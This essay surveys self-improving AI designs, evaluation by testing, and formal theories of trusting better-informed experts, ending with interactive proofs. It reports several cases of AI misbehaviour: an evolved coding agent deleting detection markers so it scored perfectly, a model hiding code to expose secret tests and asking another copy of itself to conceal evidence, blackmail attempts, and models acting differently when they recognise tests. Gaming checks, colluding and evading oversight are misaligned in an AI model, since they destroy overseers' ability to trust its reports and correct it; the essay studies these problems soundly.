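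Amin thinks two developments have made this practical. Proof checkers such as Lean can now handle large programs, and language models can suggest changes along with proofs about them. Earlier self-modifying programs had no such checks. Some experimental programming languages let a program change the rules by which it ran, which made it very hard to prove anything about what a program would do. Douglas Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s whose rules of thumb generated new rules of thumb, had similar problems.

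Amin's example uses a tower of interpreters, which are programs that run other programs. Each level runs the one below. A program at the bottom can request a change to the rule that the level above uses to apply a function to its inputs. In this language, the function comes first inside the brackets, so (+ 1 2) gives 3. One proposed change makes an expression that starts with a number multiply all its numbers together, so (2 3 4) gives 24. That expression had no useful meaning before, because 2 isn't a function. With the change, (+ 1 2) still gives 3.

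The gate accepts this change because it comes with a proof that the new language is a conservative extension of the old one, meaning that the new language adds to the old one without changing what already worked. Another proposed change would double every numerical result, so that (+ 1 2) gave 6. The gate rejects that change before it takes effect because no proof of conservative extension exists for it.

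The Löbian obstacle doesn't arise at this gate because the gate never needs line 3. It checks the proof itself, so it doesn't have to infer that a change is safe because someone has proved it safe. This is similar to A checking B's plan for the ship, except that the gate approves a change to the program instead of an action in the world.

The proof's value depends on the policy the gate enforces. Conservative extension suits a programming language, because people want their old programs to keep working. It would be a poor policy for the crane, since a new planner that had to give the old planner's answer for every ship could never unload any of them faster. Amin allows other policies, such as requiring each new version to meet a written specification. For the crane, the specification could be that no container ever passes over a person, which leaves the planner free to improve in other ways.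 But someone has to write the specification, which is much easier for a crane than for the artificial general.

In Amin's example, the gate can also be changed, but only with the approval of the gate one level up. If the tower has a top, the gate there can't improve, and every level below depends on that gate being correct. If it has no top, the tower resembles the waterfall, in that each level certifies the one below. Amin leaves open how proofs work when a system modifies itself repeatedly in this way, and which combinations of system and gate could never work. For a trained neural network, the more immediate problem is that nobody can yet write the proof a gate would check, so developers approve successors by testing them.

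## Self-improving programs that test their successors

Two designs for self-improving programs differ mainly in what they require before adopting a change. The Gödel machine, which Schmidhuber (2003) set out in *Gödel Machines*, requires a proof that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary method for acting in the world and a routine that searches for proofs. Its axioms describe its hardware, its initial code, what it knows about its environment, and a utility function that accounts for the time spent searching. The routine looks for a new program together with a proof that switching to it now has a higher expected utility than leaving the code alone. The machine then switches to the new program, which can replace any part of the old one, including the proof search.

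Suppose the program that runs the port crane finds a planner that would save an hour per ship. If it keeps its current code, it can continue searching and might find one that saves three hours. The test allows a switch only if the program can prove that switching now is better than continuing to search. Schmidhuber therefore calls any rewrite the machine makes globally optimal, given its axioms and utility function. But the proof has to put a value on the machine's own future search, whose results are still unknown.

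The machine must also ignore every improvement it cannot prove, whereas people often adopt unproven improvements by trying them out. This counts against Schmidhuber's view that the restriction should not worry anyone because without a proof "humans cannot do much either".

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The Darwin Gödel Machine tests changes to itself instead of requiring a proof that they will help. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can prove in practice whether most changes to an AI system will help. For example, even a new testing tool, which seems sure to help a program that writes code, may confuse the program if the tool was designed for a different setup.

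Their system improves a coding agent, which is a language model plus the code that gives it instructions and tools. The model itself never changes, and the agent rewrites only the surrounding code. The starting agent had one tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting whole files. Each round has five steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents.
2. Another language model reads the record of a task that the parent failed and suggests one general improvement.
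3. The parent makes this change to a copy of its own code, which produces a child.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks, and then 50 more if it can still edit code. The strongest children may go on to a larger set.
5. The child joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scored lower than its parent.

The system picks parents at random, with weights that depend on the share of tasks an agent solves, a, and the number of working children it already has, n:

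weight = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−10(a − 0.5)</sup>) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

An agent that solves half its tasks and has no children has a weight of 0.5. Once it has nine working children, its weight falls to 0.05, about the same as a childless agent that solves 20 per cent. Weak agents therefore keep a chance of having children, and some turn out to be useful ancestors. The line that led to the best agent on one benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) included two children that scored worse than their parents.

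The child program only has to do well on tasks whose results a computer can check, so the parent never has to predict what the child will do, or even understand it.

### Gains, and where they came from

Zhang and colleagues ran the system for 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. SWE-bench consists of real problems from open-source Python projects, and Polyglot has smaller exercises in several programming languages. On SWE-bench the agent's score rose from 20 to 50 per cent, close to the 51 per cent scored by the best open-source agent that people had designed. The agents had given themselves finer tools for viewing and editing files, and had learned to make several attempts at a task and use a language model to choose the best one. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000.

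The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered.

| Version of the system | SWE-bench | Polyglot (50 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20% | 14% |
| Full system | 50% | 38% |
| Always picks the best agent so far as parent | 39.7% | 30% |
| Starting agent makes every change | 39% | 28% |
| No archive, always changes the latest working agent | 23% | 14% |

The system made almost no progress without the archive, because one bad change handicapped everything built on it. Self-improvement in the strict sense, where better agents also make better changes, contributed less. When the original agent made every change, the system still gained 19 of the full system's 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of its 24 on Polyglot. The full system cost more than twice as much to run on SWE-bench as this version, so some of the remaining difference may come from extra spending.

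Some of the gains carried over to benchmarks and language models that the agents had not evolved with. The best SWE-bench agent scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score. When the researchers gave it a newer language model, it solved 59.5 per cent of SWE-bench tasks, against 19 per cent for the starting agent with the same model. But the agent that had evolved on Polyglot gained only about one point with each of the two other models they tried.

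### A perfect score for the wrong reason

In a separate experiment, the researchers asked the system to fix a fault in the language model. When its input grew very long, the model sometimes wrote out a command and its result as text without running the command. In one case it wrote that six tests had passed when it had run none.

To detect this, the agent's code added a marker to the record whenever a tool really ran. If a marker turned up in text the model had written, the model was imitating a tool. One agent reduced the fault and scored 1.67 out of 2. Another scored a perfect 2 after two changes, but it had removed the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone. The model still invented results, and the checking program could no longer detect them.

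The agent could not see the checking program in this case, and the researchers report that this kind of cheating was more frequent when the program was visible. They could recognise the trick because the change was a few lines of readable code. They warn that repeated self-modification could make the code too hard for people to follow, which would leave the score as the only evidence.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) surveyed 1,250 papers in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* and concluded that self-improving systems improve most where the check on their work is most reliable. Coding is a favourable case because a program either passes its tests or fails them, but robots are harder to check. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (2026) describes 123 rounds in which an AI agent tried to improve a robot's skills. The tests came from imperfect models of physics that people had written,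 and the paper concludes that a strong optimiser "finds the evaluator's errors before it finds the task". A crane program that tested its successors in simulation would face the same difficulty.

### Successors to the design

Later work has changed almost every part of the Darwin Gödel Machine. The Huxley-Gödel Machine changes how the system picks parents. It scores an agent together with all its descendants because, as *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) explains, an agent's own benchmark score is a poor guide to how good its descendants will be. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine's designers also proved that, under certain assumptions, a system that knew the true value of this measure could simulate Schmidhuber's machine. A real system can only estimate that value from the descendants it has already tested.

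*Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) bases each change on more evidence, such as one agent's attempts at several tasks or a comparison with an agent from another line. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists 78.3 per cent for this system on 60 SWE-bench tasks and 56.7 per cent for the Huxley-Gödel Machine. The two systems used different language models, so we can't tell from these figures which method is better.

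In the original system, people wrote the step that suggests improvements, and no agent could change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, let the agents rewrite this step too. They evolved agents on two other tasks, judging research papers and designing rewards for a simulated robot, then had them build programs to grade solutions to mathematical olympiad problems. Over 50 rounds, the evolved agents made a lot of progress, while the original agent made little or none. Most of this benefit came from the part of the agent that makes changes, which is good evidence that this part had become better at improving things in general. However, the starting program scored zero only because its answers were in the wrong format, so part of the gain was probably easy to get. In the main experiments, people still set the rules for choosing parents and scoring agents.

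Other designs use a statistical test instead of the proof Schmidhuber wanted. *SGM* (2025) limits the probability that the system will ever accept a change that doesn't improve its score. With a total limit of 5 per cent, a system could allow a 2.5 per cent risk on the first change, 1.25 per cent on the second, and keep halving the risk for each later change. The guarantee covers only the measured score, so it would not have stopped the agent that removed the markers. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) uses a similar test but doesn't claim to prove the whole system safe, because the program that proposes changes may learn to exploit the risk that the test still allows.

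### How a useless loop can seem to improve

Choosing the highest of many noisy scores makes progress look larger than it is. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, calculate the apparent progress when no change helps. If a system tests its starting agent and 99 equally good alternatives, and adopts each one that beats the best score so far, on average it will adopt about four and its final score will exceed the first by about 2.5 standard deviations.

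Suppose every agent has a 20 per cent chance of solving any task, and each attempts 60 tasks. The standard deviation of an agent's score is then about 5 percentage points, so the system would appear to improve from 20 to about 33 per cent, though none of the agents is better than another. This assumes that the agents' errors are independent, but agents that attempt the same tasks tend to make the same mistakes, which would shrink the effect.

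The Darwin Gödel Machine gained 30 points on SWE-bench, too many to explain this way, and its best agents were also tested on 140 additional tasks. But its gain on Polyglot was smaller on the full benchmark than on the 50 tasks used to develop its best agent. That agent scored 38 per cent on those 50 tasks and 30.7 per cent on the full benchmark, while the starting agent scored about 14 per cent on both.

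The remedy is to test the final agent on tasks that played no part in choosing it. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving, and found that 60 per cent did this. Only 22 per cent repeated the whole process and tested the results at least twice. In a random sample that a person checked independently, the figures were lower, at 45 and 14 per cent.

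New tasks are not enough if the same kind of judge marks them. A judge that scores long answers higher will reward an agent for writing them during development and again in the final test. Switching judges may not help if both have the same bias. Chen and colleagues cite a model that learned to produce wrong answers that its own judge accepted, as did judges from other model families.

### The case for testing

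A major advantage of testing over proof is that people can do it now. Testing needs no axioms about the successor or theory of how the successor reasons, so the Löbian obstacle doesn't arise. It also works on language models and can check things a proof would have to assume, such as whether the tools work as described.

A tester can also be much weaker than the agent. Someone who cannot fix a bug can still run the program and see whether the bug is gone. Tests can even reveal changes that nobody was selecting for. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) measured how often a line of agents cheated on 38 new tasks by raising their scores without doing what the task intended. The rate fell from 55 per cent for the first agent to 39 and then 32 per cent for later ones, although the system had selected them only for their scores on other tasks. An agent designed by people cheated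 on 39 per cent, only about three tasks more than the final agent.

### When the score depends on what counts as cheating

A weak tester's advantage depends on its ability to tell a real solution from a fake one. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the 50 per cent time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This is the length of task that a model completes on half its attempts, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested in the same setup. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden code that contained the expected answer.

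| How METR treated detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Excluding the attempts with cheating removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. An earlier METR test, of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, gave 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350 minutes.

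None of the three treatments is clearly right. Counting cheating as failure makes sense if the question is whether the model can do honest work, but a model that cheated might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting it as success credits the model with skills it didn't use, although finding hidden tests is also a skill. METR did not consider any of the figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities.

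METR could adjust only for the cheating it detected. A more capable model might cheat in ways the testers don't recognise, which would inflate its score.

### Agents that know they are being tested

Tests of good behaviour can also mislead because an agent that recognises a test can behave well until it is over. METR observed "substantial situational awareness" in GPT-5.6 Sol, along with reasoning about the evaluation itself. In the Anthropic experiment with the fictional firm, Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail far more often when it concluded that the situation was real. Its conduct in an obvious test was therefore a poor guide to its conduct elsewhere, though this doesn't establish that it was deliberately hiding anything.

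More tests may not help. Suppose the staff think there is an 80 per cent chance that the general is sound, a 15 per cent chance that it is dangerous but can't recognise exercises, and a 5 per cent chance that it is dangerous and can. An exercise exposes a dangerous general nine times in ten, unless the general recognises the exercise, in which case it always passes. After one clean exercise, the chance that the general is dangerous falls from 20 to about 7.5 per cent. However many clean exercises follow, that chance can't fall below 5 ÷ 85, or about 6 per cent, because they can't rule out a dangerous general that recognises them.

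METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more dangerous tendencies. If later models misbehaved much less, METR might become more worried, because the models could have learned to avoid detection. This is reasonable, but it makes a clean record hard to interpret, since a model that had really improved would also have one.

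METR therefore gives weight to evidence from outside the tests. OpenAI monitored how its own staff used the model and found several incidents, including some in which the model had tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. OpenAI also avoided training the model on its written reasoning. Such training would have given the model a reason to conceal its intentions there. METR says that ordinary tests before release cannot establish whether training has taught a model to evade monitoring, because this requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. The developer controls that access. OpenAI also had to approve METR's report before publication and could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on confidential information, though METR says the review did not change any of its conclusions.

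## When it pays to let a better-informed agent decide

An agent can pass its tests because it wants the right things or because it knows that it is being tested. Anyone who has to trust it therefore needs to consider separately what it knows and what it wants. Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Understanding Trust*, separates the two in an example. Bob believes that Alice knows everything he knows and possibly more. He doesn't necessarily share her goals, but he expects her to achieve them at least as well as the best plan he could think of would.

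Bob can't work out Alice's next action, so he predicts the outcome from her goals. If she wants cheese, he expects her to end up with cheese. He also learns from her actions, so when she turns left, he concludes that there is probably cheese there. He doesn't need to track her beliefs separately, because he doesn't think she is mistaken about anything. A chess player who sees Deep Blue sacrifice its queen reasons the same way.

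Demski calls this Vingean agency and notes that it disappears if Bob comes to understand more than Alice does. If Bob gets a map of all the cheese and learns that Alice always walks to the nearest piece, he can compute every turn she will make and learns nothing new from her choices. Similarly, someone who knows how ants follow scent trails can explain how they reach sugar without supposing that they are looking for it. So whether Alice is a Vingean agent or a predictable mechanism depends on what the observer knows.

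Every useful simplification arguably works like this. Someone who tracked every molecule could predict that a balloon will rise without using the idea of density, and nobody thinks this is a problem for density. But Bob can't do that kind of detailed calculation. If he could compute Alice's choices, he could make them himself and would have little reason to let her decide.

### What a bet is worth in Alice's hands

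Suppose Bob must bet either for or against rain tomorrow. He wins 1 if he is right and loses 1 if he is wrong. His credence in rain, meaning the probability he gives it, is 0.6, so betting on rain is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 to him on average.

Alice will see a satellite picture before she has to bet. Bob thinks it will leave her with a credence of either 0.9 or 0.3, with equal chance, and that she will be right to hold whichever it is. At 0.9 she would bet on rain, which is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. At 0.3 she would bet against it, which is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Letting her decide is worth the average, 0.6, which is three times the 0.2 Bob would expect from deciding himself, even though he can't predict her bet.

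The whole gain comes from the chance that Alice will choose differently from Bob. If the picture could move her credence only to 0.7 or 0.5, she could never do better than bet on rain. Delegating would then be worth (0.4 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.2, the same as if Bob decided himself.

If Alice wants Bob to lose, she will make the worse bet each time, and delegating is worth −0.6. If she is hostile with probability p, delegating is worth 0.6 − 1.2p, which is more than 0.2 only if p is below one third. Bob can tolerate that much doubt only because a hostile Alice can do no more than lose the bet. If she could do 100 units of damage, he should delegate only if the chance of hostility is below about 1 in 250. A government considering an AI general is closer to this case.

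A hostile Alice can still be informative. If Bob were certain that she wanted him to lose, he could bet against her choice and expect to win 0.6. This would stop working once she realised he was doing it, because she could then choose by tossing a coin.

### Reflection

The formal study of this kind of trust began with a principle about trusting oneself. As Spohn (2023) explains in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that people should defer to their own future credences. If P₀ is a person's credence today and P₁ is their credence tomorrow, then for any claim A,

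P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r

In words, if I suppose that I will give A a probability of r tomorrow, I should give it r today. Haim Gaifman generalised this in 1988. In his sense, Alice is an expert for Bob if he would adopt her credence on learning it. Bob treats her as an expert in the betting example, since he would move his credence to 0.9 on learning that hers was 0.9.

If Bob has evidence Alice lacks, he would ignore that evidence by copying her credence. In Adam Elga's 2007 version, Bob should instead adopt the credence he thinks Alice would have if she also knew what he knows.

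Reflection also implies that a person's credence today is the average of their possible later credences, weighted by how likely each is. Bob's figures satisfy this, because the average of 0.9 and 0.3 is 0.6. If he thought Alice was equally likely to end up at 0.9 or 0.5, his own credence should already be 0.7.

Huttegger (2024), in *Superconditioning*, proved that a set of possible changes of mind can be represented as learning new facts exactly when they average out in this way. The person doesn't have to be able to say what the facts are. This lets Bob check Alice without understanding her evidence. If she also starts at 0.6, and he expects her to end up above 0.6 whatever the picture shows, then something other than evidence must be moving her.

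If Alice is an expert for Bob and shares his goals, he can't expect to lose by letting her decide. Whatever her credence is, he would adopt it if he knew it, so the option that looks best to her would then look best to him too. Judged by that credence, her choice is at least as good as the one he would have made without her information. This holds for every credence she might have, so her choice is at least as good on average. An agent that acts only on proofs, like the crane program, can't use this argument, because it needs certainty and the argument only shows that her choice is at least as good on average.

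### Reasons to distrust a later opinion

A later opinion isn't always a better one. *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009) lists six kinds of counterexample to van Fraassen's principle. In one, due to David Christensen, a drug makes people 99 per cent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone about to take it should not already be that sure. In another, due to William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget the meal and to remember only that they have spaghetti on 10 per cent of evenings. They should not be only 10 per cent sure, during the meal, that they are eating spaghetti.

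Patrick Maher's example is closer to the case of Alice and Bob. A listener is 90 per cent certain that Persi, a magician, knows how a fair coin landed. Persi is so persuasive that the listener will be certain of whatever he reports. If he reports heads, there is a 90 per cent chance that he knows and a 5 per cent chance that he has guessed correctly, so the coin landed heads with probability 0.95. Under van Fraassen's principle, however, the listener's current probability for heads, given that they will later be certain of it, should be 1.

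Briggs corrects the principle by subtracting the expected error:

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D<sub>r</sub>

D<sub>r</sub> is the amount by which the person expects the later credence r to exceed what the evidence then supports. In Persi's case it is 1 − 0.95 = 0.05. If D<sub>r</sub> is close to zero, the person should nearly obey the original principle. The corrected formula follows from the laws of probability, so the difficulty is in estimating D<sub>r</sub>. If an AI general can make any plan sound convincing, the ministers it advises will have to estimate D<sub>r</sub> before the briefing, because afterwards they will feel certain whether or not the evidence supports the plan.

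Van Fraassen defended his principle by arguing that anyone who violates it will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. A bookmaker could offer Persi's listener such a set. Before Persi speaks, the bookmaker pays the listener 95 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if the coin landed heads, and they agree that the sale is void unless Persi convinces the listener that it did. Once convinced, the listener thinks the ticket is worth a full dollar and buys it back at that price, so the bookmaker makes 5 cents. The bookmaker also bets 2.5 cents, at even odds, that Persi won't convince the listener, and so ends up 2.5 cents ahead whatever happens.

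Briggs accepts that the bets are certain to lose but not that the listener's present beliefs are at fault. The listener loses because of a mistake they expect to make later, which their present beliefs correctly take into account. Briggs calls this self-doubt, to distinguish it from beliefs that contradict one another.

The original principle still holds for someone who is certain that they will learn only true things and update on them correctly. Suppose a scientist at a small university believes she has made a great discovery, but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their discoveries within three months, for good reasons. Briggs accepts the uncomfortable consequence that if the scientist trusts her future judgement, she should lower her confidence now, before she has seen any of the evidence against her discovery.

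### Experts who doubt themselves

Gaifman's definition fails for experts who are unsure whether they are the expert, whom Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) call modest in *Deference Done Better*. Suppose Bob's expert is whoever in the office is best informed, and that person is only 90 per cent sure of being the best informed. If Bob supposes that Alice is the best informed, then on that supposition he must be certain that she is. But if he copies her credences, he must be only 90 per cent sure. He can't do both, so he can't defer to a modest expert under Gaifman's definition.

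A popular repair is for Bob to adopt the credences that the expert would have after learning that she is the expert. Dorst and colleagues argue that this principle is too weak. In their example there are two possibilities, a and b, and Bob thinks them equally likely. Whichever is true, the expert gives it a probability of only 20 per cent. If she learned that she was the expert, she would know which possibility was true, so Bob can satisfy the repaired principle. But if she bets for him on a or b, with 1 to win or lose, she will pick the false one and lose. His expected gain from placing the bet himself is 0, so he should keep the decision.

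Dorst and colleagues therefore define deference through decisions. Bob defers to Alice if, whatever choice he faces, he expects to do at least as well by letting her credences settle it as by using his own. They assume that she chooses according to his goals. They prove that this is equivalent to a condition on estimates, which they call Total Trust. For any quantity X and any threshold t,

E<sub>Bob</sub>(X | E<sub>Alice</sub>(X) ≥ t) ≥ t

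where E is a person's estimate. For example, if Bob learns only that Alice expects at least 10 millimetres of rain, he should expect at least 10 millimetres too. A modest expert can meet this condition. Suppose that she gives a 90 per cent when a is true and gives b 80 per cent when b is true. She is never certain, but she always leans the right way, so she would win every even bet she made for Bob.

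They also prove that Bob defers to Alice in this sense exactly when he expects her estimates to be more accurate than his on every reasonable measure of accuracy. Being more accurate on one measure isn't enough. In an example adapted from theirs, a forecaster is equally likely to give rain 90 or 40 per cent. When she gives 90 per cent, it rains eight times in ten, and when she gives 40 per cent, it never rains. Bob's credence is 40 per cent. A common measure of error squares the gap between the credence and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0. On that measure, her average error is 0.165 and his is 0.24. If someone offered a ticket for 85 cents that pays a dollar if it rains, Bob wouldn't buy it, but the forecaster would buy it whenever she was at 90 per cent and would lose 5 cents each time on average. So Bob shouldn't let her make this decision, even though she is more accurate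 than he is on that measure.

Most deference is also limited to a subject. People trust a weather forecaster about rain, but not about whether to throw out old bananas. Within one subject, Bob can sensibly delegate to an expert even if he wouldn't copy her credences. Suppose a forecaster always puts the chance of rain at 100, 60 or 0 per cent. She says 60 per cent on half of all days, and it rains on half of those. She says 100 and 0 per cent on a quarter of days each, and is then always right. If Bob knows her record and hears her say 60 per cent, his own credence will be 50 per cent.

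Dorst and colleagues show that Bob should still be willing to let the forecaster make any decision that depends only on whether it rains. Suppose a ticket that pays a dollar if it rains costs 55 cents. Bob, who thinks rain is 50 per cent likely, won't buy it on his own. If the forecaster decided for him, he would gain 45 cents on a quarter of days and lose an average of 5 cents on half of them, for an average gain of 8.75 cents a day. But if Bob could ask for her forecast first, he would buy only when she said 100 per cent, and would gain an average of 11.25 cents a day. Asking and then deciding is better than delegating here, provided there is time to ask and she answers honestly.

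### An expert with slightly different aims

It is harder to get honest advice from an expert whose aims differ slightly from yours. The economist Wouter Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that letting such an expert decide is better than asking for advice, as long as the difference in aims is small compared with your uncertainty about what to do.

Suppose ministers must decide how many troops to send to a front. The right number, s, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1 million. The general knows s but prefers to send more, s + b. The ministers' loss is the square of the difference between the number sent and s, measured in millions of troops. If they decide without the general, their best guess is 500,000, and their average loss is 1/12. If the general decides, their loss is always b². Delegating is better than guessing if b is below the square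 root of 1/12, or about 290,000 troops.

The ministers could also ask the general for s. But if they believed the answer, the general would report s + b, and if they subtracted b to allow for this, the general would add more. When b is 100,000, the most that the general can credibly tell them is whether s is above or below 300,000. They would then send 650,000 or 150,000, the middle of each range. When s is exactly 300,000, the general wants 400,000, which is halfway between those two numbers. The general therefore prefers 150,000 when s is lower and 650,000 when s is higher, and has no reason to lie. The average loss is about 0.031, about three times the loss from letting the general decide.

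The ministers may do better still if they let the general decide up to a set limit. The best limit is 1 million minus b. If b is 100,000, the limit is 900,000, and the general reaches it only when s is between 800,000 and 1 million, a range whose midpoint is 900,000. The table gives the ministers' average loss under each arrangement.

| Extra troops the general wants | Ministers guess | Ministers ask, then decide | General decides | General decides, up to the best limit |
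|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.083 | 0.031 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| 200,000 | 0.083 | 0.061 | 0.040 | 0.029 |
| 400,000 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 0.160 | 0.075 |

The ministers have to commit to this arrangement. Dessein found that keeping a veto usually leaves the person who delegates worse off, unless the difference in aims is extreme. Presumably, an expert who expects a veto proposes whatever is likely to pass, so the proposal reveals less of what the expert knows. He also found cases where it is best to hand the decision to an intermediary.

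These calculations assume that the ministers know b. Suppose instead that the general has a 90 per cent chance of wanting 100,000 extra troops and a 10 per cent chance of wanting 900,000. Although the general's aims are probably close to the ministers', the average loss from full delegation is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09, which is worse than guessing. A limit of 900,000 troops reduces the loss to about 0.032. So a limit is most useful when the ministers are unsure of the general's aims, but it protects them only against the kind of excess they thought to limit.

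### How a novice finds an expert

Bob began with firm opinions about Alice, including how often she would be right. Someone who knows nothing about a subject has no such opinions, and Gaifman's definition doesn't provide them. As Spohn points out, it makes "trust the experts" true by definition, because it defines an expert as someone whom one trusts in this way. Defining experts by their degrees and posts would make them easy to find but wouldn't guarantee their reliability.

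The philosopher Alvin Goldman asked in 2001 how a novice could choose between two apparent experts who disagree. He considered five kinds of evidence: agreement from other experts, credentials, signs of bias, track records, and the arguments the two give.

Agreement between experts adds evidence only if they reached their views separately. Suppose a novice starts out undecided on a yes-or-no question, and each expert is right 80 per cent of the time. If two independent experts agree, the chance that they are right is 0.64 ÷ (0.64 + 0.04), or about 94 per cent. If the second always repeats what the first says, the chance is still 80 per cent. So a government that consulted ten copies of the same AI general would learn nothing from their agreement. A novice who relies on credentials still has to know whether the people who award them are reliable.

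Evidence of bias helps a novice judge whether an expert wants what the novice wants. In the rain bet, Bob could accept almost a one in three chance that Alice wanted him to lose, so a novice with little at stake may not need much reassurance. With more at stake, even a small financial interest on the expert's part could be a good reason to look for someone else.

Goldman suggested that track records might be the novice's best evidence, because people can often check a prediction they couldn't have made. Someone who knows no astronomy can still see whether an eclipse happens on the predicted day. But the best record in a large field may be due to luck, just as the best score among many self-improving agents may be. Testing the chosen expert on new questions would help, but this takes time, and for decisions like going to war there are few past cases to check.

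A novice usually can't judge the experts' arguments directly, because they depend on facts and methods the novice doesn't know. Goldman thought a novice could still notice when only one expert answers the other's objections. This is some evidence of who knows more, and researchers have begun to study how well this test works when AI systems argue in front of weaker judges. But a quick and fluent reply may only reflect practice at debating, and a novice who judged by fluency would probably choose Persi even when he was guessing.

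## Interactive proofs: a weak verifier questions an all-powerful prover

Computer scientists have found a way to question a stronger party without being swayed by its fluency, which can mislead a novice. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof-Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1985) defined an interactive proof as a conversation between a prover and a verifier. The prover has unlimited computing power and tries to convince the verifier that a claim is true. The verifier can do only calculations whose length grows modestly with the length of the claim, but she can use coin tosses to choose her questions.

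Such a conversation counts as a proof if it meets two conditions, which later authors named completeness and soundness. Completeness means that if the claim is true, a prover who follows the rules will almost certainly convince the verifier. Soundness means that if the claim is false, no prover has more than a small chance of convincing her, whatever he does. That chance depends only on her own coin tosses. Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that the verifier, whom they call B, doesn't have to trust or even know the machine she is questioning: "It is enough for B to trust the randomness of its own coin tosses."

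The verifier can reduce the small probability of error by repeating the conversation. If she accepts a false claim one time in three after a single conversation, she will accept it less than one time in a thousand if she holds 101 separate conversations and goes by the majority.

### Two graphs and a hidden coin

Suppose a friend tells a colour-blind person that two balls, which look identical to her, are different colours. She can put them behind her back, toss a coin to decide whether to swap them, show them again and ask whether she swapped them. If the balls are identical, the friend can only guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers in a row are therefore strong evidence that the friend is telling the truth.

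Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson apply the same idea to a mathematical claim in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991). A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. Anyone who knows the right renumbering can prove that two graphs are isomorphic by writing it down. It is less obvious how to prove that no renumbering works, since there are about 2.7 × 10<sup>32</sup> possible renumberings for a graph with 30 points. When they described their method, nobody knew of a kind of short written proof that would work for every non-isomorphic pair.

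Their verifier secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs, renumbers its points at random and sends the result to the prover, who has to say which graph it came from. If the graphs are not isomorphic, a prover with enough computing power can always tell. If they are isomorphic, the renumbered graph is equally likely to have come from either, and no amount of computing power will help him. His chance of guessing right in all m rounds is then 2<sup>−m</sup>.

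The prover's answers reveal to the verifier only how her own coins landed, which she already knew. They convince her because a prover who was wrong about the graphs could not have kept answering correctly. She never sees a solution, so this goes further than recognising one that she could not have found. She also gains no skill, so if somebody else sent her a renumbered copy of one of the graphs, she would be no better at telling which graph it was.

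The prover must not see the coin, or he could pass every round without knowing anything about the graphs. But Goldwasser and Sipser later showed that any claim that has an interactive proof with secret coins also has one, with different questions, in which the prover sees every toss.

But the verifier does need coins of some kind. If her questions followed a fixed rule, a prover could work them all out in advance and write down the whole conversation, so she could check nothing beyond what short written proofs already cover. The same is true if she insists on never accepting a false claim, even by bad luck. An interactive proof depends on a stronger party being unable to predict a weaker one. This doesn't contradict the Vingean principle, since being more capable doesn't help the prover predict a fair coin.

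### The sumcheck protocol

For several years, most experts thought interactive proofs could do little more than written ones. *Algebraic Methods for Interactive Proof Systems* (Lund, Fortnow and colleagues, 1992) changed this by introducing a new method. Its best-known form is the sumcheck protocol, in which a prover convinces a verifier of the value of a sum with far too many terms for her to add up.

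As a small example of each step, let g(x, y) = x + y + xy. When x and y are each 0 or 1, the four values of g are 0, 1, 1 and 3, which sum to 5. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then start again at 0.

1. The prover claims that the sum is 5.
2. He adds up the values for y = 0 and y = 1 but leaves x as an unknown, X. This gives X + (2X + 1), so he sends 3X + 1.
3. The verifier puts 0 and 1 in place of X and gets 1 and 4. They add up to 5, as they should.
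4. She draws a random number from 0 to 100 and gets 7. Since 3 × 7 + 1 = 22, the prover must now show that g(7, 0) + g(7, 1) = 22.
5. He sends g(7, Y), which is 8Y + 7.
6. She puts in 0 and 1 and gets 7 and 15, which add up to 22. She then draws 10, and 8 × 10 + 7 = 87.
7. She works out g(7, 10) herself. It is 7 + 10 + 70 = 87, so she accepts the claim.

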